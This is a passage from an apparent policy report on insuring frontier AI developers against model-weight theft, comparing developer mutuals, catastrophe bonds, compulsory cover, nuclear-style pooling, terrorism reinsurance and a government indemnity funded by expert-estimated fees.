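Many of the people who recommend insurance would profit from it. Rune Kvist, a former Anthropic employee, co-founded AIUC, which has backing from the Lloyd's insurance market. Trout and several of his co-authors on the report comparing AIUC-1 with its rivals also work there. The report discloses this conflict of interest and lists AIUC-1's disadvantages. Laboratories also have an interest in insurance, because a small policy may reassure investors and cost less than securing the weights. An insurer that wants regulators to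 rely on its judgement could publish how well its security ratings predicted claims among its ordinary cyber customers, because it has thousands of them and only a handful of laboratories.

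## Could a shared pool, compulsory cover or a government backstop make the risk insurable?

A direct audit might reveal more about a laboratory's security than a premium does, but it wouldn't compensate anyone after a theft. Several proposals would change who bears the loss. Developers could insure one another, investors could take on the risk through bonds, a law could require developers to buy cover, or a government could promise to pay what private insurers can't.

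Five obstacles have kept ordinary cover small. Nobody knows how likely theft is, many losses could occur at once, limits are low, policies may exclude attacks by states, and insurers gain little from much of the security that would protect third parties.

| Arrangement | What it mainly solves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual owned by developers | State exclusions, and part of the weak incentives | Unknown probability, correlation |
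| Catastrophe bonds | Small limits, if investors will pay for them | Unknown probability, high cost |
| Compulsory insurance | Developers' weak incentive to buy cover | Small limits, correlation |
| Industry pool with government above it, as for nuclear power | Small limits | Unknown probability, few members |
| Government reinsurance, as for terrorism | Correlation, small limits | Weak incentives, secret thefts by states |
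| Government indemnity with risk-based fees | Correlation, small limits, state exclusions | Unknown probability |

### A mutual owned by the developers

A mutual is an insurer owned by its customers, also called a group captive when those customers are a few large companies. Shipowners have insured one another through mutuals for about two centuries, and Trout and colleagues want frontier developers to insure one another against catastrophes in the same way. They base their proposal on NEIL, the nuclear operators' mutual. NEIL's members must also join INPO, the industry's monitoring body (Trout 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*). INPO once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by passing its unheeded warnings to the company's board and the nuclear regulator.

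Unlike a captive with a single owner, a mutual can move part of a loss to other companies. Suppose five equally risky laboratories form a mutual that pays the victim $300 million for each confirmed theft and then collects the money equally from all five. After one theft, each pays $60 million, so the laboratory that lost its weights receives $240 million from the others. If a state uses one flaw to steal from all five, each laboratory pays $300 million and receives $300 million, so the mutual spreads none of the loss.

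A mutual could agree to cover theft by anyone, including states. Its members would have good reason to want this, since states are the attackers they are least able to stop. Any reinsurers might still insist on a war exclusion, and the members would then pay for state thefts themselves.

Each member would also have a reason to care about the others' security. Trout and colleagues expect a mutual to spread good practice, put pressure on careless members and pay for safety research that no company would fund alone. But laboratories are competitors, and few would want a rival to see how they guard their weights. The mutual could employ its own inspectors and keep their findings from the members. Its premiums would reflect each member's security only if the members let those inspectors set different prices, and a majority might prefer to charge everyone the same.

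### Catastrophe bonds

In a catastrophe bond, investors put money into a trust and receive interest. If a specified disaster happens, the trust uses some or all of the money to pay claims. Otherwise, the investors get their money back when the bond ends. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes such bonds for AI and names hedge funds and specialist investment funds as likely buyers. These investors already hold bonds that cover hurricanes and other disasters, so they could spread the risk even if only a few laboratories took part.

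The cover would be expensive because investors have to supply the full amount at the start. For the policy that pays $300 million after any theft, an extra return of 10% on that capital would cost $30 million a year. Adding the $6 million expected loss and $2 million of expenses brings the yearly cost to $38 million, compared with $18 million when an insurer holds only $100 million against the policy. If investors accepted an extra 5% instead, the $38 million would fall to $23 million. Trout and colleagues estimate that catastrophe bonds make up only about 0.5% of the cyber market.

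Investors like these bonds partly because a hurricane rarely causes a stock market crash, but an AI catastrophe might. Trout and colleagues report that the leading AI-related companies account for about three quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch. An investor who owned those shares and an AI catastrophe bond could lose money on both at once, so they would want a higher return.

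Whether a cyber bond pays after an act of war depends on what triggers payment. Beazley's $140 million bond, issued around the end of 2023, pays based on Beazley's own losses. If Beazley's policies exclude a state attack, Beazley has no loss to pass on to investors. A Lloyd's war clause in the underlying policies can therefore limit such a bond even if the bond's own terms don't include one. A bond covering the theft of model weights could avoid this by paying after any confirmed theft, though investors would charge for the added risk.

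A bond's market price could also give outsiders information that a private premium doesn't. If each laboratory had its own bond, a fall in one bond's price might show that investors had become more worried about that laboratory. A single bond covering all five laboratories would show only what investors thought of the group. Trout and colleagues are cautious about this idea because developers know far more about their risks than investors do. Someone would still have to inspect a laboratory before investors could set a sensible price.

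### Compulsory insurance

In his 2024 paper, Trout argues for compulsory insurance partly because developers may be unable to pay for a catastrophe. He adds that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, a form of the winner's curse. Compulsory insurance would make even an overconfident company pay a premium for a remote risk. It would also prevent safer laboratories from dropping out and leaving insurers with only the riskiest customers.

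Trout would combine the insurance with a new liability rule for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer's liability would be capped. It would also be strict, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness, and exclusive, so they could sue only the developer and not, for example, its cloud provider.

Strict liability would make a large difference after a theft by a state. Under negligence law, a laboratory may owe nothing if no reasonable precaution would have kept the intruder out, and its liability insurer would then owe nothing either. Under Trout's rule, the insurer would have to pay if victims could trace the harm to the stolen model and the policy did not exclude attacks by states. The law would need to forbid that exclusion, because otherwise a laboratory could comply by buying a policy that did not cover thefts by its most capable attackers.

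The cap is the most controversial part. In response to the objection that it creates moral hazard, Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays, so compulsory insurance with a cap well above the developer's assets would still be an improvement. He doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers much more careful. But developers have since become richer. A $100 billion cap would be less than Anthropic's cash and investments in June 2026, and would protect the company more than its victims. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September 2026 that the government should not give laboratories a liability exemption, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*.

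In his 2025 article, Trout rejects a "broad, shallow and permissive" compulsory insurance requirement and prefers one that covers only the catastrophes ordinary policies exclude. His preferred requirement would apply to a few major developers and encourage them to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. It would also ban captives with a single owner, because a laboratory insured by its own subsidiary still bears its own losses.

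Suppose such a law required the hypothetical laboratory to buy $2 billion of cover for external harm. Its insurer would expect to pay $2 million a year (0.1% × $2 billion). Insurers told Trout that smaller policies cost 6% to 10% of the limit. At that rate, the premium would be $120 million to $200 million, or 60 to 100 times the expected payment. A mutual would be more attractive than a commercial insurer at those prices because it could return unused premiums to its members. Either policy would cover only 2% of a $100 billion loss.

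A law requiring developers to buy insurance can't easily make insurers sell it. Massachusetts began requiring car insurance in 1927, and other states followed, but insurers are willing to sell that cover because millions of drivers make a large and profitable market. If no insurer would sell a frontier laboratory $2 billion of cover, the requirement would effectively ban developing frontier models until the laboratories formed a mutual insurer.

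Compulsory premiums could also keep small companies out of the market. Trout answers that a few companies will probably dominate frontier AI anyway, and that including every developer helps keep premiums down. Insurance wouldn't be the main cause of concentration, then, but it could still make it worse. A size threshold would help by exempting companies whose models are of little interest to a state.

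### How the nuclear industry shares a loss

In the 1950s, no insurer would offer unlimited cover for a nuclear accident, as Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI and the law*, recall. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, and in 2024 extended it to the end of 2065. The law now provides compensation in stages:

- Private insurers pay the first $500 million of damages.
- The owners of all large American power reactors then contribute, whichever reactor had the accident. Each reactor's maximum share is about $158 million before a small surcharge, and owners pay it in yearly instalments.
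- If the damages are higher still, Congress must consider what further compensation to provide.

Trout and colleagues put the nuclear industry's contribution at about $13 billion. With some 95 reactors and the 2023 inflation adjustment, it is now closer to $15 billion. The government does not automatically pay the rest, although Trout and colleagues describe it as doing so. The law limits the industry's liability and commits Congress to act, so victims of a very large accident would depend on a later vote for further compensation.

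Five AI developers could raise the same $15 billion by contributing $3 billion each. The richest could pay that more easily than many utilities, but a smaller developer might go bankrupt paying for a theft from a competitor. The nuclear industry also has a federal regulator and inspections by a separate insurer to help it judge who is creating the risk.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, criticizes the fees that the government charged nuclear operators for indemnifying them. Each plant's fee was its maximum power output multiplied by a fixed amount, so an operator couldn't lower the fee by running the plant more safely. An AI fee based only on a model's size would have the same fault, because a laboratory that improved its security from SL3 to SL5 would pay as much as before.

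Benjamin Gil Friedman, writing in Lawfare, proposes going further than the nuclear law by making the other frontier developers cover all the damage that a developer could not pay for itself. If a developer with $20 billion went bankrupt after causing $100 billion in damage, four equally risky competitors would owe $20 billion each. Friedman would set each company's share by its riskiness, perhaps estimated from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. None of these measures how well a developer guards its weights, so the formula would also need a security rating.

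A scheme like the one for nuclear accidents would probably pay after most peacetime thefts. Price-Anderson excludes claims arising from an act of war, but secretly copying a company's files would rarely count as one. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a law review article, proposes a similar scheme for technologies such as health care tools and autonomous vehicles. Those products have many users, and their accidents could provide the kind of claims data that insurers lack for the theft of model weights.

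### What the terrorism programme would pay

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress created a programme under which the government shares insurers' terrorism losses. It applies only if the Treasury secretary certifies an event as an act of terrorism and insured losses exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance the programme covers. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses. Total insured losses above $100 billion a year fall outside the programme.

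An insurer with $1 billion of these premiums and $700 million of terrorism losses would pay a $200 million deductible and a fifth of the remaining $500 million. In total, the insurer would pay $300 million and the government would pay $400 million. Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection, but the government must later recover some of its costs through a surcharge on policyholders.

The programme almost certainly wouldn't pay for a spy who quietly copied a model. To certify an attack, the Treasury secretary must find that the attackers were trying to coerce the public or the government, but a spy wants to go unnoticed. A later attack using the stolen model could qualify if it was meant to coerce. Even then, the government would reimburse insurers only for losses that their policies covered. Britain's Pool Re has covered physical damage from cyberterrorism since 2018, CSIS reports,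 but copying files causes no physical damage.

Trout and colleagues call the American programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, finds that the programme has helped stabilise the market and that insurers would probably limit cover or withdraw without it. Both claims can be true, because a free backstop can keep insurance available while giving insurers less reason to demand precautions.

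The programme expires on 31 December 2027, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*. A bill moving through the House in 2026, H.R. 7128, would extend it for seven years with much the same structure. The bill would also require the Treasury to announce within 30 days of an event that it had started the certification process.

### The unfinished plan for a cyber backstop

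American officials have discussed a separate programme for cyber catastrophes for several years, but it was still a proposal in late 2026. In November 2023, the Treasury official Graham Steele described a "tentative conclusion" that any federal response should focus on catastrophic risk and leave the rest to commercial insurers (Claims Journal, *Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Warranted With Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2023). A RAND report in June 2025 found enough justification to explore federal support, but recommended that the government collect incident data first (Livesay, *RAND proposes federal cyber insurance data repository*, 2025).

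Three months later, GAO (2025) reported that the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security had still not completed its recommendations to assess whether cyber risk needed a federal insurance response. In May 2026, the Washington think tank FDD (2026) urged the Treasury to recommend a new cyber reinsurance programme to Congress. It argued that adapting the terrorism programme would not be enough, because terrorism probably accounts for only a fraction of the cyber losses that companies want to insure.

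FDD's programme would concentrate on risks that insurers already cover. If a thief used a stolen model to attack thousands of businesses, the programme might help insurers pay those businesses, but it wouldn't pay for the laboratory's lost advantage. If it followed the underlying policies, their war exclusions would still apply.

Support for a backstop specifically for AI liability is no further along. Hindustan Times reports that some industry officials have asked the US government for one. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* (October 2026) says that none of the competing AI proposals in Congress is likely to advance soon and that liability for frontier developers is unresolved.

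### A coverage tower for AI catastrophes

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by Trout and colleagues, combines several of these arrangements in a hypothetical coverage tower. Ordinary insurers would take the first losses and help set prices and handle claims. A developers' mutual would supply much of the capacity that ordinary insurers could not, and catastrophe bonds would bring in money from investors. The government would pay only the losses above these private layers.

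They expect private markets to cope, though with difficulty, with catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. The proportions in their diagram of the tower are illustrative. CSIS interprets their proposal as about $500 million from private insurers and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. The next table applies CSIS's version to the $100 billion of external harm. It assumes that the mutual and bonds form a single $20 billion pool, which five developers pay for equally.

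| Who pays | With the amounts in the nuclear law | With a $20 billion industry pool |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Five developers together | $15 billion ($3 billion each) | $20 billion ($4 billion each) |
| Government, if it agrees to pay the rest | $84.5 billion | $79.5 billion |

At a 0.1% yearly chance of the harm, the government's expected cost in the last column is $79.5 million a year for this one laboratory. If the government charged nothing for the cover, that whole amount would be a subsidy. A measure that halved the chance of harm after a theft would save the government about $40 million a year but the private layers only about $10 million, so the private layers alone would give insurers and developers too little reason to pay for such measures.

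Trout and colleagues reply that taxpayers are already exposed, because a government can't credibly refuse to help after a disaster. If it promised help in advance, it could set conditions such as contributions, disclosure and minimum security. For weight theft, a security requirement might help more than the premium. The government could make SL4 a condition of the backstop even if private insurers had no reason to pay for it under ordinary policy wording. Trout and colleagues also accept that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse, and that insurance can't replace law enforcement.

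### CSIS's four proposals

In September 2026, CSIS recommended preparing a federal backstop but introducing it last. Its plan has four parts:

- An incident database would combine voluntary, anonymous reports with compulsory reports of severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure.
- State and federal officials would review AI exclusions, map the gaps they create, and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI.
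- A layered backstop would place federal money above private insurance and an industry pool.
- Licensed private bodies would verify AI systems against agreed standards.

CSIS argues that companies can share reports of AI incidents more safely than reports of cyber incidents, because a report that a chatbot invented a medical code gives attackers nothing useful. But a report on how thieves reached a laboratory's weights could help other attackers, so the database would need to keep such reports strictly secret. Even then, it would hold too few of them to give insurers a reliable estimate of the probability of theft any time soon.

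The backstop's trigger would need the most careful drafting. CSIS, citing the Merck litigation, wants the law to define in advance which kinds of foundation-model failure qualify, how large the losses must be and who certifies the event. But a stolen model can cause a catastrophe while working as designed. A law that covered only model "failure" might exclude the misuse of stolen weights, so it would have to cover theft explicitly and specify whether theft by states qualifies.

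Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about AI's insurability were exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market will grow. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop will never pay out and so will cost nothing. But developers and insurers might take less care if they expected the government to pay, a moral hazard that CSIS's reply overlooks.

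The proposal for licensed verifiers has advanced furthest. Connecticut plans to license up to five in a voluntary pilot from July 2027. A bipartisan draft bill in the House would require large frontier developers to hire a verifier within a year and repeat the review every six months. Weil objects that developers will choose lenient verifiers, and CSIS answers that public licences and bans on financial ties would limit the problem. Fathom, which developed the idea, paid for the CSIS report. Verifiers could help insurers price weight security if their standards covered it, but a state's best operations would still be hard to imitate in a test.

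### A government fee based on expert estimates

In his 2024 paper on uninsurable risks, Trout proposes that the government, rather than private insurers, cover the largest losses. Developers training models above a certain size would have to buy a government indemnity, a promise to pay for harm the developers cause, with a fee for each training run. The government would estimate the damage from various disasters, and independent experts and developers would estimate the likelihood of each in a regular survey.

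The survey would reward honest answers through a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents estimate a risk and predict what others will answer. They earn a reward if their own answer is more common than the panel predicted. For example, if respondents expect 20% of the panel to choose "1 in 1,000" and 40% do, those who chose it score well. People who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than others do, so an honest answer has the best chance of exceeding the panel's prediction, provided most others are honest too.

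Developers would still want to report a low risk to reduce their fees. Trout suggests making the survey rewards much larger, or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its fee. He would also make independent experts the great majority of respondents and fine developers that colluded. The survey has a security advantage because a developer could express its private knowledge as a probability without revealing which defence was weak.

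Some of the fees would pay for safety research through matching grants. In its basic form, the matching formula adds the square roots of companies' contributions to a project and squares the result. If five developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $25 million, including $20 million from the government. A single contribution of $5 million would receive no match. The formula directs more government money to research that several companies value, such as better ways to protect weights, but it also gives a company an incentive to disguise its money as several contributions. Trout's proposal would therefore need safeguards against fraud as well as collusion.

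Under this scheme, the government could pay after a theft by a state without depending on five developers to fund the whole loss. It could also use intelligence that it would never show a private insurer. But the fee would reflect security only if the survey assessed each laboratory separately. Trout recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. On that basis alone, two laboratories training similar models would pay the same even if one had reached SL4 and the other only SL2.

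Critics could fairly call the fee a guess, because it depends on the experts' estimates. For the hypothetical laboratory, a fee equal to the expected external harm would be $100 million a year if the experts put the chance of harm after a theft at 5%, but $200 million if they put it at 10%. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* calls missing historical data the core challenge in insuring AI, and paying experts for their opinions doesn't supply that data. Trout argues that the survey would gather more private knowledge, at lower cost, than a government agency working alone, but he admits that both the survey method and the matching grants need more testing. Charging no fee would also rest on a guess, and a less plausible one, because it would treat the government's promise as if it cost nothing.
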